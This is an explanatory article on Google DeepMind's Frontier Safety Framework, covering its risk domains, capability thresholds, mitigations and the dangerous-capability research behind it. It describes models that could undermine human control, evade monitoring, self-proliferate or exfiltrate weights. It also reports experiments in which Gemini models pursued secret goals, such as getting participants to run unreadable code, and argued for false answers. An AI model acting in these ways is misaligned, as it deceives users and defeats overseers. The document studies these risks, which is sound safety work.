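# Why Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers the risk domains it does

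## The Frontier Safety Framework and its list of risk domains

The Frontier Safety Framework is a policy of Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini AI models. It sets out how the company looks for dangerous abilities in its most advanced models and what it does when it finds them. The framework lists a few risk domains, which are kinds of danger such as cyberattacks. For each domain, it defines levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind tests its models against these levels and plans further safeguards when a model comes close to one.

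Google DeepMind has published four versions of the *Frontier Safety Framework*: 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026). The list of risk domains changed with each new version. Version 3.1 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for machine learning research and misalignment. This last domain covers models that speed up or automate AI development and models that act against human intentions or control.

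### Origins and authorship

Other AI developers have similar policies, and version 1.0 cites those of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a team member of the research organisation GovAI, describes Google DeepMind as the third frontier AI company to adopt such a policy.

Eight people, including Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah, developed version 1.0 under a leadership group that included Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. According to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the company's Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contributed expertise. For version 2.0, the company also took input from outside groups such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 list no authors, but Flynn, King and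 Dragan signed the announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

In August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that 90 of the specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to Google's public policy division in September (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*).

### Scope

The framework covers severe harm that could result from a model's powerful capabilities. Dragan and colleagues gave exceptional agency and sophisticated cyber skills as examples, and wrote in 2024 that models could not yet pose these risks. Google handles other risks under its AI Principles, a general statement of how it means to develop AI, and under its wider safety practices. Google DeepMind describes the same division on its public safety page. A harm missing from the list of domains may therefore still fall under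 another Google policy.

Version 3.1 extends the framework in two places to cover harm that is "significant but not severe". The GovAI analysis objects that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, even though this is almost the only difference between the two thresholds in the CBRN domain.

### Threat models and thresholds

Work on a domain starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, the steps involved, and what the AI model contributes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that for cyberattacks, the company divided past attacks into phases and asked specialists what each phase costs and how much of it AI could take over.

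The company derives Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) from its threat models. A CCL is a capability threshold at which a model, without mitigations, may pose heightened risk of severe harm. Reaching a CCL triggers action but does not mean that harm will occur. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind described its CCLs as deliberately conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

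The framework covers two broad kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, either through the company's products or with a stolen copy of the model. Misalignment risk is the risk that the model itself acts against human intentions or control. Machine learning research falls under both, because a model that speeds up AI development could help a hostile group build dangerous systems, and could also cause harm inside the lab that runs it without anyone directing it to.

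Many of the misuse thresholds depend on uplift, which is the extra ability a model gives an actor compared with a stated baseline. A model that adds little to what other chatbots already offer may add a lot to what a person could do without any chatbot, so the choice of baseline affects the result. Version 2.0 measured uplift for CBRN against a baseline without generative AI, but measured uplift for high-impact cyberattacks against the AI tools of 2024. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has used a baseline without generative AI for all misuse thresholds. For instance, when experts tested Gemini 3 Pro for help with CBRN weapons, they compared its answers with what a person could find on the internet.

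### Testing

An early warning evaluation tests how close a model is to a CCL or TCL. Because models improve between rounds of tests, the company also sets an alert threshold before a CCL. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Unlike an alert threshold, a TCL marks an ability that could itself lead to significant harm if the company did nothing about it.

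In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and algorithmic progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Later versions set no such intervals. Under version 3.1, the company normally does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the model if capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

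The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro shows these terms in use. The model solved 11 of 12 hard problems in one set of cybersecurity challenges but completed none of the 13 in a second set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had met the alert threshold for cyber but had not reached the CCL, and it kept mitigations in place as a precaution. When the evidence is too uncertain for such a conclusion, the company labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly.

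### Mitigation

When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of security and deployment mitigations. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, version 3.1 also allows the company to move the alert threshold.

Security mitigations protect a model's weights, its trained numerical parameters, against theft and tampering. Anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. The framework grades this protection in security levels. Version 1.0 used Google DeepMind's own scale, from 0 to 4. Later versions follow a scale published by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development and level 4 for models that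 can fully automate it. For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Deployment mitigations limit what users, or the model itself, can do with a dangerous capability once the model is in service. They include safety training, monitoring, closing accounts and verifying users. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes a requirement the company added that year. When a model reaches a misuse CCL, staff must write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the mitigations have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Under version 3.1, the same kind of review applies to machine learning research, where it also covers high-risk uses of a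 model within Google.

The framework's wording on what happens if safeguards are not ready has loosened over time. In version 1.0, the company said it would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, it said a response plan "may involve" a pause. Under version 3.1, it can release a model only if it decides internally that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may consider whether other companies have already released comparable models with weaker safeguards. The company can therefore take other chatbots into account when deciding on a release, even though it leaves them out of the baseline for uplift.

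### The domains by version

The table lists every threshold in each version by name. Entries are CCLs unless marked as TCLs. "ML R&D" is the framework's abbreviation for machine learning research and development.

| Risk domain | 1.0 (17 May 2024) | 2.0 (4 February 2025) | 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Removed | – | – |
| Biosecurity, later CBRN | Bio amateur enablement level 1; Bio expert enablement level 1 | CBRN uplift 1 | CBRN uplift level 1 | CBRN uplift level 1; CBRN uplift TCL |
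| Cyber | Cyber autonomy level 1; Cyber enablement level 1 | Cyber autonomy level 1; Cyber uplift level 1 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| Harmful manipulation | – | – | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) |
| Machine learning research | ML R&D level 1; ML R&D level 2 | ML R&D uplift level 1; ML R&D autonomy level 1 | ML R&D acceleration level 1; ML R&D automation level 1 | ML R&D acceleration level 1; ML R&D automation level 1 |
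| Misalignment | Named as future work | Instrumental reasoning levels 1 and 2, in a separate section on deceptive alignment | Instrumental reasoning levels 1 and 2, illustrative and outside the list of domains | Merged with machine learning research; Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |
| Total | 7 CCLs | 5 misuse CCLs and 2 deceptive alignment CCLs | 5 CCLs and 2 illustrative CCLs | 5 CCLs and 2 TCLs |

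Version 1.0 of the framework, from 2024, covered biosecurity but not the chemical, radiological and nuclear risks included under the later CBRN label. One of its two biological thresholds concerned help for non-experts with known biological threats, and the other concerned help for experts (people with a PhD or more) in developing new ones. Google DeepMind named chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for later inclusion and noted that it already tested its models for capabilities in those fields. The autonomy domain, which appears in no other version, had a single threshold, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware.

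Version 2.0 widened biosecurity to CBRN and dropped autonomy. It treated machine learning research as a misuse risk, alongside CBRN and cyber. A new section, separate from the misuse domains, covered the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control, which Google DeepMind at the time called deceptive alignment. Its two thresholds concerned instrumental reasoning, here meaning a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around oversight.

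In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which means causing large-scale harm by misusing a model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour. It also reduced the cyber domain to one CCL and took machine learning research out of the misuse category. Misalignment kept its own section under that name, but Google DeepMind stated in a footnote that it did not count misalignment as a domain because the approach was exploratory. Version 3.0 therefore has four domains, although a reader could easily count five from the section headings.

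Version 3.1 also has four, since misalignment entered the list by joining machine learning research. The five CCLs kept their wording from version 3.0:

- CBRN: the model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in scenarios the company uses for reference, to add expected harm on a severe scale.
- Cyber: the model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to have the same result.
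- Harmful manipulation: the model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, again with severe harm as a reasonable expectation.
- Machine learning research, acceleration: people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate.
- Machine learning research, automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

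The CBRN TCL repeats the first of these for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL is almost identical in wording to the lower of the two earlier thresholds for instrumental reasoning. A model reaches it when, without further mitigations, the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to the higher threshold, which was for models that could do so even under monitoring.

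Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's site in late September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, uses slightly different vocabulary. It still assesses the model by CCLs and TCLs and keeps the headings for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but it groups machine learning research and misalignment under "Loss of Control".

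## How Google DeepMind says it selects domains and sets thresholds

Google DeepMind says it chooses domains by surveying the risks its models could pose and keeping those that could be severe. To set thresholds within each domain, it says it traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for such a path. The company has published a general rule for the thresholds, but for the domains it mostly refers to its own early research.

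Since 2024, Google DeepMind has identified risk domains before looking for paths to harm. In version 1.0 of the framework, it wrote that it determined Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) by analysing several high-risk domains. In version 3.1, it made the survey of domains a separate stage called "risk identification".

### Choosing the domains

For the survey, Google DeepMind considers what its models can do, how they tend to behave, and what tools and access they have. Version 3.1 also names internal risk taxonomies (lists that sort risks by type), internal expertise and relevant external research as inputs. Staff then judge which risks could be significant or severe. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and may change the domains as a result. The review draws on evaluation results, new research and information that companies share through industry forums.

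This process led to the current domains, where Google DeepMind expects severe risks from future models to be most likely. Its wording has become firmer over time. In version 1.0, the company wrote that the risks "seem most likely" to arise in the chosen domains. In version 2.0 it wrote that it believed this, and since version 3.0 that it had "determined" this. It still describes the evidence as early research.

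Calling some risks the most likely implies a comparison with others, but Google DeepMind has not included one in any version of the framework. The four versions give no probabilities, do not rank the domains, and do not list candidates that the company considered and rejected. Version 1.0 did name a few candidates, such as misalignment, that later became domains, and a short footnote in version 2.0 explains why the company dropped autonomy. If a risk never appeared in the framework, a reader can't tell whether the company studied it and found it less serious or did not study it.

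Part of the list originated outside the company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind researchers plan to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The paper says the AI safety community has identified persuasion, cybersecurity, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses as particularly worrying domains. As evidence, it cites an international scientific report with input from representatives of 30 countries, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind itself.

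Agreement between these companies would be stronger evidence if each had drawn up its list independently. Google DeepMind cited the other two policies in version 1.0, and its own policy isn't independent evidence for its choice of domains. The international report is better evidence in this respect because many of its contributors work outside the companies.

The paper is also the closest thing to a longer public explanation of the framework. Rohin Shah and Lewis Ho worked on both the paper and the first two versions of the framework. Google DeepMind cites the paper in versions 3.0 and 3.1 as a reference for safeguards, not as the basis for its list of domains. The paper therefore shows how people who worked on the framework reasoned, but the company may have had other reasons too.

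### What counts as severe

The survey separates severe risks from the rest, so the list depends on what "severe" means. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and they deliberately leave the threshold open. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly qualifies, while a fatal self-driving car crash does not, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. For cases in between, they think society should decide based on how much risk it is willing to tolerate.

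Google DeepMind has to sort risks now, before society has settled how much harm counts as severe. It has not published a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage that would make a harm severe. Two people could therefore apply the same procedure to the same evidence and choose different domains because they disagree about how much harm is severe.

The authors explain why the company acts on early evidence. For most risks, they favour releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and then fixing them. This doesn't work when the first incident could be a catastrophe. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis before any test. But precautions based on little evidence are more likely to be useless or harmful, a problem the authors call the evidence dilemma.

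As a compromise, Google DeepMind's researchers work on risks when they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise, and defer the others until more is known. In 2025, they deferred the risks of superintelligence and of goal drift, in which an AI system's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. Deferring a risk is reasonable if researchers will be able to foresee it later. They expect to, because they assume that AI capabilities don't make large sudden jumps when computing power and research effort grow gradually. They accept that developers would very likely miss some major problem if AI went in one step from chatbots to systems that could replace all human economic work.

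This assumption also supports the rule's limiting of CCLs to foreseeable paths to harm. Google DeepMind leaves out paths it can't yet foresee, and relies on progress being gradual enough for it to notice them in time to add a threshold.

### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues sort the risks from AI into four areas by what causes the harm, because risks with similar causes tend to need similar safeguards.

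| Risk area | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system is an adversary | An AI system gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance |
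| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and similar forces | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities until people lose control |

These areas are broader than the framework's risk domains. For example, a cyberattack, which is in one of the domains, could be misuse if a criminal orders it or misalignment if a model starts it against its developer's wishes. The areas can overlap, as when a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company. The authors say the four areas are not exhaustive.

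The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment, the two risk areas that involve an adversary. A person or model trying to cause harm can look for gaps in the safeguards, so ordinary precautions may not be enough.

Mistakes do not involve an adversary. The authors argue that testing and other standard safety engineering already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI mistakes. Defences built against deliberate attacks should also stop accidents. Mistakes should become rarer as models improve, since they result from a lack of ability or information.

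The paper gives two exceptions. An AI system that does new scientific research could develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and a military under competitive pressure could use AI where a single error has extreme consequences. The case for leaving out mistakes is therefore strong for ordinary industry, where careful engineering is normal, but weaker where people have a reason to skip it.

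The authors leave out structural risks for a more practical reason. These are harms from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one model would not have prevented them. Each may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create alone. This reason concerns what a company can do more than how likely or serious the harms are, so a government could accept it and still rank structural risks first.

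Google DeepMind has since moved slightly beyond this division. In version 3.1 of the framework, it names structural risks as one way AI that speeds up AI research could lead to severe harm, but the framework still has no separate domain for them.

"Loss of control", a heading in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, is hard to place in just one of the four areas. Shah and colleagues class it as misuse if someone deliberately gives an AI system control, misalignment if a misaligned system takes control, and a structural risk if society gradually hands control over.

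### From paths to thresholds

Once it has chosen a domain, Google DeepMind uses threat models to look for paths to harm within it. According to Shah and colleagues, the threat models also cover attackers' motives and the damage that would follow.

In an invented example of how a path leads to a threshold, a criminal group wants to shut down a power company. It has to find a weak point in the company's network, write code that exploits it, move through the network unnoticed and disable the equipment. Specialists conclude that most such groups fail at writing the code and at staying unnoticed, so those two capabilities make up the minimal set. A model that has both reaches the CCL even if it is poor at everything else, while a model that only helps the group find weak points does not.

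Google DeepMind can follow this rule more closely in some domains than in others. For its CBRN scenarios, it drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own experts, according to its report on Gemini 3 Pro. It also estimated how much harm each scenario could cause. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because there are few past events to learn from, but uses them to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention.

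The company made no such estimates for AI research. It considered the scenarios too abstract, uncertain and new to model quantitatively, and set the CCLs "in a holistic sense" at levels where it saw a meaningful need for stronger mitigations. The link between the path and the threshold is looser here. An outsider could check whether criminals fail at the two steps in the power company example, but nobody can make a similar check for a world in which AI has automated AI research, because such a world has no precedent.

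The anonymous GovAI analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* suggests that the company could better justify its choice of CCLs and TCLs. The rule for choosing them is clear enough, but the framework does not show how the company applied it. It lists the thresholds but leaves out the scenarios, the estimates and the capabilities the company considered necessary.

### Additional expected harm

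In version 2.0, the misuse thresholds mostly described how much help a model could give. For example, a model reached the CCL for high-impact cyberattacks if it cut the cost of such attacks at least tenfold. This left it unclear how far CCLs translate into real harm, as Google DeepMind admitted in the same version. Cheaper attacks may do little extra damage if defenders improve at the same time, and a much smaller saving could do a lot of damage if many groups want to attack and lack only the money.

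In version 3.0, Google DeepMind made harm part of the definitions of all three misuse CCLs, which now refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Flynn and colleagues explained that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest governance.

Google DeepMind has not published a formula for additional expected harm. A simple way to calculate it is to multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success, once with the model and once without. The difference is the additional expected harm. The numbers in this table are invented:

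| | Attempts per decade | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without generative AI | 20 | 1% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| With the model | 30 | 2% | 5,000 | 3,000 |

In this example, the model leads to ten more attempts and doubles the chance that each one succeeds, which adds 2,000 expected deaths per decade. If a successful attack killed 5 people instead of 5,000, expected deaths per decade would rise by only 2, from 1 to 3. The model helps attackers equally in both cases, so a threshold based only on capability would treat them alike, while one based on expected harm would distinguish them.

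Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI, so the full 2,000 deaths count towards the CCL, even if other chatbots would already bring the expected deaths to 2,900 without this model. Compared with a world that has those chatbots, the model would add 100 deaths.

The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of success with the model were 1.2% instead of 2%, the additional harm would fall to 800 deaths. At 5%, it would be 6,500. Specialists could easily disagree by this much about a kind of attack that has rarely or never happened.

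Another difficulty is that the phrase "at severe scale" is ambiguous. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, and so do 1,000 separate attacks that each kill one person. The company does not say whether the total harm has to be severe or whether at least one attack does. Shah and colleagues apply "severe" to single incidents and exclude harm that happens regularly, which suggests the second reading. If Google DeepMind reads the phrase the same way, a model that helped with a very large number of small crimes might never reach a CCL.

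Google DeepMind applied the new definition to Gemini 3 Pro. In its report on the model, the company wrote that it now assesses expected harm more directly, instead of focusing on capability in isolation, as it had before. Although an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new version, which the company considers better calibrated to real-world harm. The change is a reasonable response to the doubt the company expressed in version 2.0, but it does not remove that doubt, because the company still has to estimate the harm and has called its CBRN estimates highly uncertain.

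The two CCLs for AI research do not mention expected harm, so they leave open how capability translates into harm, as version 2.0 did.

### From "no threshold reached" to "acceptable risk"

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model has reached no CCL or TCL. It reasons that such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. Shah and colleagues call this an inability safety case, an argument that a model is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if someone wanted it to.

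The argument holds only if the company has listed all the main paths to severe harm and each path requires the capabilities in its threshold. If both are true, a model without those capabilities can't help anyone follow any of those paths.

A missing path is the more serious problem for the choice of domains. Google DeepMind has no threshold for a danger outside its list, so a model would pass the assessment however capable it was in the missing domain. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on threat modeling when they write that their approach to misuse should keep working "as long as threat modeling identifies the risks" in time. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for further domains, which reduces the problem if it finds them early enough.

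The other condition fails if someone can cause the harm without a capability that Google DeepMind considered necessary. In the power company example, the criminals might bribe an employee for a password instead of using code to break in. A model could then help them with everything else while remaining below the CCL.

People can also combine a model with other tools. Shah and colleagues consider that dangerous capabilities may come from combining several components that are each easy to reproduce. Google DeepMind expects faster AI research to come more from systems of models built into a workflow than from a single model. It partly allows for this by testing models with tools and extra computing time, so that it assesses the kind of system people are likely to build.

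Google DeepMind now defines the CBRN and cyber CCLs by whether a model adds severe expected harm, so a model below the CCL does not add such harm, more or less by definition. The argument could now go wrong in determining whether a model is below the CCL, which is difficult. The CBRN threshold also applies only to the company's reference scenarios, so it can miss a path to harm that isn't among them.

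Google DeepMind can test only indirectly whether a model would help an amateur build a biological weapon, because it can't have someone try, for ethical and practical reasons. It uses substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. The company describes the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore some reason to think a model is safe, but a model can score high without being dangerous.

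A low score can also mislead if the testers did not draw out the model's full abilities. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which techniques including tools and step-by-step reasoning improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. They say that how much effort testers should put into this is still an open question. Google DeepMind adds a safety margin to its decisions to allow for the limits of its tests and threat models.

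Version 3.1 also leaves a gap for significant harm, because it sets TCLs, the thresholds for significant harm, only for CBRN and for stealth and situational awareness. In cyber and harmful manipulation, the lowest threshold is the CCL for severe harm. A model could therefore help with cyberattacks that do significant damage without reaching any threshold. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of a model below all thresholds on the grounds that it should be unable to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm, and in this case that would be false. The company says it may add TCLs for more risks as its threat modelling develops.

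Google DeepMind says in version 3.0 that it applies mitigations throughout a model's life for many kinds of risk, whether or not the model has reached a CCL. It also says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The GovAI analysis criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

### What "rationale" means in each version

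The tables of CCLs might show why a domain is on the list, since every version of the framework gives some form of rationale there, but the meaning of "rationale" has changed between versions. In version 1.0, the rationale column explains why a capability is dangerous. For example, Google DeepMind argued that people with little expertise can already carry out cyberattacks on poorly protected organisations, but that fully automating these attacks would make them much cheaper and possible on a large scale.

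In version 2.0, the column is headed "Recommended security level and rationale". The entry for the same kind of attack begins with almost the same sentence. That sentence had explained why the attacks were a concern, and it now introduces an argument for a moderate level of protection. Google DeepMind considered what thieves could do with the model's weights and noted that cyber defences may improve as models do. It concluded that the harm from theft was uncertain and that this counted against more expensive security.

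When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said that recommending a security level for each CCL helped it identify where the greatest risk required the strongest protection.

The framework does not rank its domains, and the recommended security levels are a poor substitute for a ranking because the company also considers who is likely to steal the weights and how much the protection would slow innovation. In version 3.1, for example, it warns that a leak in the CBRN domain could be highly damaging, since some CBRN threats are hard to defend against. It still recommends a lower security level for CBRN than for AI research, partly because the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to have the skill to steal it.

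Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the framework after the column had changed, so the domain's table has never explained why the capability is dangerous. The rationale gives two reasons against costly security: harm from manipulation would develop more slowly, and society has ways to defend itself. The entry therefore explains why the company is less worried about stolen weights in this domain, but not why it added the domain.

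The column leaves much unexplained even about security levels. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommended level for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation from 2 to 2+. It left the rationales for cyber and manipulation unchanged and barely edited the one for CBRN. It explained the increase in the change log instead.

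## The dangerous-capability research that preceded the framework

When Google DeepMind announced version 1.0 of the framework, Dragan and colleagues wrote that it "builds on our research" on evaluating critical capabilities in advanced models. Two papers contain most of that research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, from May 2023, argued for testing models for dangerous capabilities and listed nine of them. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, from March 2024, described such tests on the first Gemini models. Some of the domains in version 1.0 follow from these papers more closely than others.

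Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe co-wrote the 2023 paper and later developed version 1.0 of the framework or led the work on it. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind also thanked Toby Shevlane and Mary Phuong, the two papers' lead authors. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan write in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that the Frontier Safety team both works on the framework and runs the tests.

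### The argument for testing

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that general-purpose models pick up some abilities during training that nobody intended or predicted. A company could therefore end up with a model that is good at deception, hacking or weapons design without having tried to build one. People could misuse these abilities, or the model could use them harmfully by itself if its training had gone wrong.

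"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes two kinds of tests. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. The paper predicts that alignment will be harder to test, because a model might behave well in a test but badly when it gets a real opportunity to gain influence, and a model that recognises a test could behave well on purpose.

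"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggests a rule that does not require knowing a model's intentions. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The model does not need every skill needed to cause the harm, because a user, hired workers or another AI system could supply the rest. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) work in a similar way.

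The 2023 paper is more specific than the framework about how much harm counts. Its examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also includes serious disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse. These political examples matter for the choice of domains because they bring large-scale manipulation within the paper's scope even if nobody dies from it.

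Shevlane and colleagues limited their 2023 paper to misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind researchers did the same in their 2025 paper on AGI safety, but for a different reason. The 2023 paper left out structural risks because testing a model reveals little about harms that depend mostly on society, and it left out harm from incompetent models because existing tests of accuracy and reliability cover it. The focus on misuse and misalignment therefore began partly as a decision about what new model tests could usefully measure. That is a good reason to limit a paper about testing, but it does not show that the other risks are smaller.

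### The nine capabilities

The paper lists the following dangerous capabilities:

- Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, avoiding detection inside a network, and hiding subtle bugs in code written for others.
- Deception: making people believe false things and keeping up the lie, for example while posing as a human.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs or getting them to do things they otherwise would not do, including unethical acts.
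- Political strategy: the planning and social understanding that someone needs to gain and use political influence.
- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, for example with instructions for a biological weapon.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something unexpected happens.
- AI development: building new AI systems, adapting existing ones for dangerous tasks, or making the people who build them more productive.
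- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and telling whether it is in training, under test or in use.
- Self-proliferation: escaping from its local environment, earning money, buying cloud computing and running many other AI systems.

The paper calls this list non-exhaustive and does not describe a formal method for drawing it up. It explains that most of the capabilities are useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and that some would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. The list excludes skills useful for almost everything, such as browsing the internet. The paper does not rank the nine capabilities or estimate how likely each is to cause extreme harm.

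The list seems to have come mainly from the literature and discussion among specialists. The authors thank the participants of an online discussion about the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations, both held in February 2023. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team was already testing models for self-proliferation.

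This breadth is a strength because the list reflects more than one company's view. It is also another reason to doubt that the companies drew up their lists independently. Some OpenAI and Anthropic staff helped write this paper, and both companies published their own safety policies later in 2023.

The nine entries also differ in kind. Weapons acquisition is close to a harm in itself, whereas long-horizon planning is a general skill that would be just as useful for running a building project. Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous situations to involve several capabilities at once. Google DeepMind needed the framework's domains to be kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks, so it could not turn each capability into a domain.

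### The tests on Gemini 1.0

In the March 2024 paper, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. Google had already summarised its tests in the models' technical report, *Gemini* (2023), which describes the tests as an early warning system that can show where more safety work is needed. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues, 2024) later reported results from many of the same tests on a smaller open model, with Gemini 1.0's scores for comparison.

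#### Persuasion and deception

The researchers ran four experiments with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants:

- In "Charm Offensive", a participant and the model pretended to be friends catching up after a long time. The participant then rated the model on qualities such as kindness and trustworthiness.
- In "Hidden Agenda", participants thought they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn something new. The model had a secret goal. It tried to get them to click a suspicious link, find a researcher's email address, or run unreadable code in their browser.
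- In "Money Talks", participants received a £20 bonus, and the model tried to persuade them to give as much of it as possible to charity.
- In "Web of Lies", the model argued for either the true or the false answer to a simple factual question, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. Participants stated their belief and their confidence before and after the conversation.

The table shows some of Riviere and colleagues' results for the two Gemini 1.0 models. Ultra was the more capable model.

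| Experiment and measure | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charm Offensive: felt a personal connection | 65% | 69% | – |
| Charm Offensive: found the model trustworthy | 66% | 63% | – |
| Hidden Agenda: clicked the link | 43% | 18% | – |
| Hidden Agenda: found the email address | 4% | 18% | – |
| Hidden Agenda: ran the code | 4% | 14% | – |
| Web of Lies: average shift towards the true answer | 22% | 21% | 20% |
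| Web of Lies: average shift towards the false answer | 9% | 1% | 23% |

In Web of Lies, the models were about as persuasive as a human when they told the truth and much less persuasive when they lied. The human results are less precise, with a margin of error of 13 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 5 for the models. In Money Talks, average donations ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, and talking to a model made no significant difference compared with asking people how much they wanted to give.

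Hidden Agenda had the most worrying results, with more than one in eight participants running unreadable code at Ultra's request. But the experiment had no human persuader for comparison, and people may be less careful in a paid study. Riviere and colleagues suspected that participants' trust in the study helped all the models succeed.

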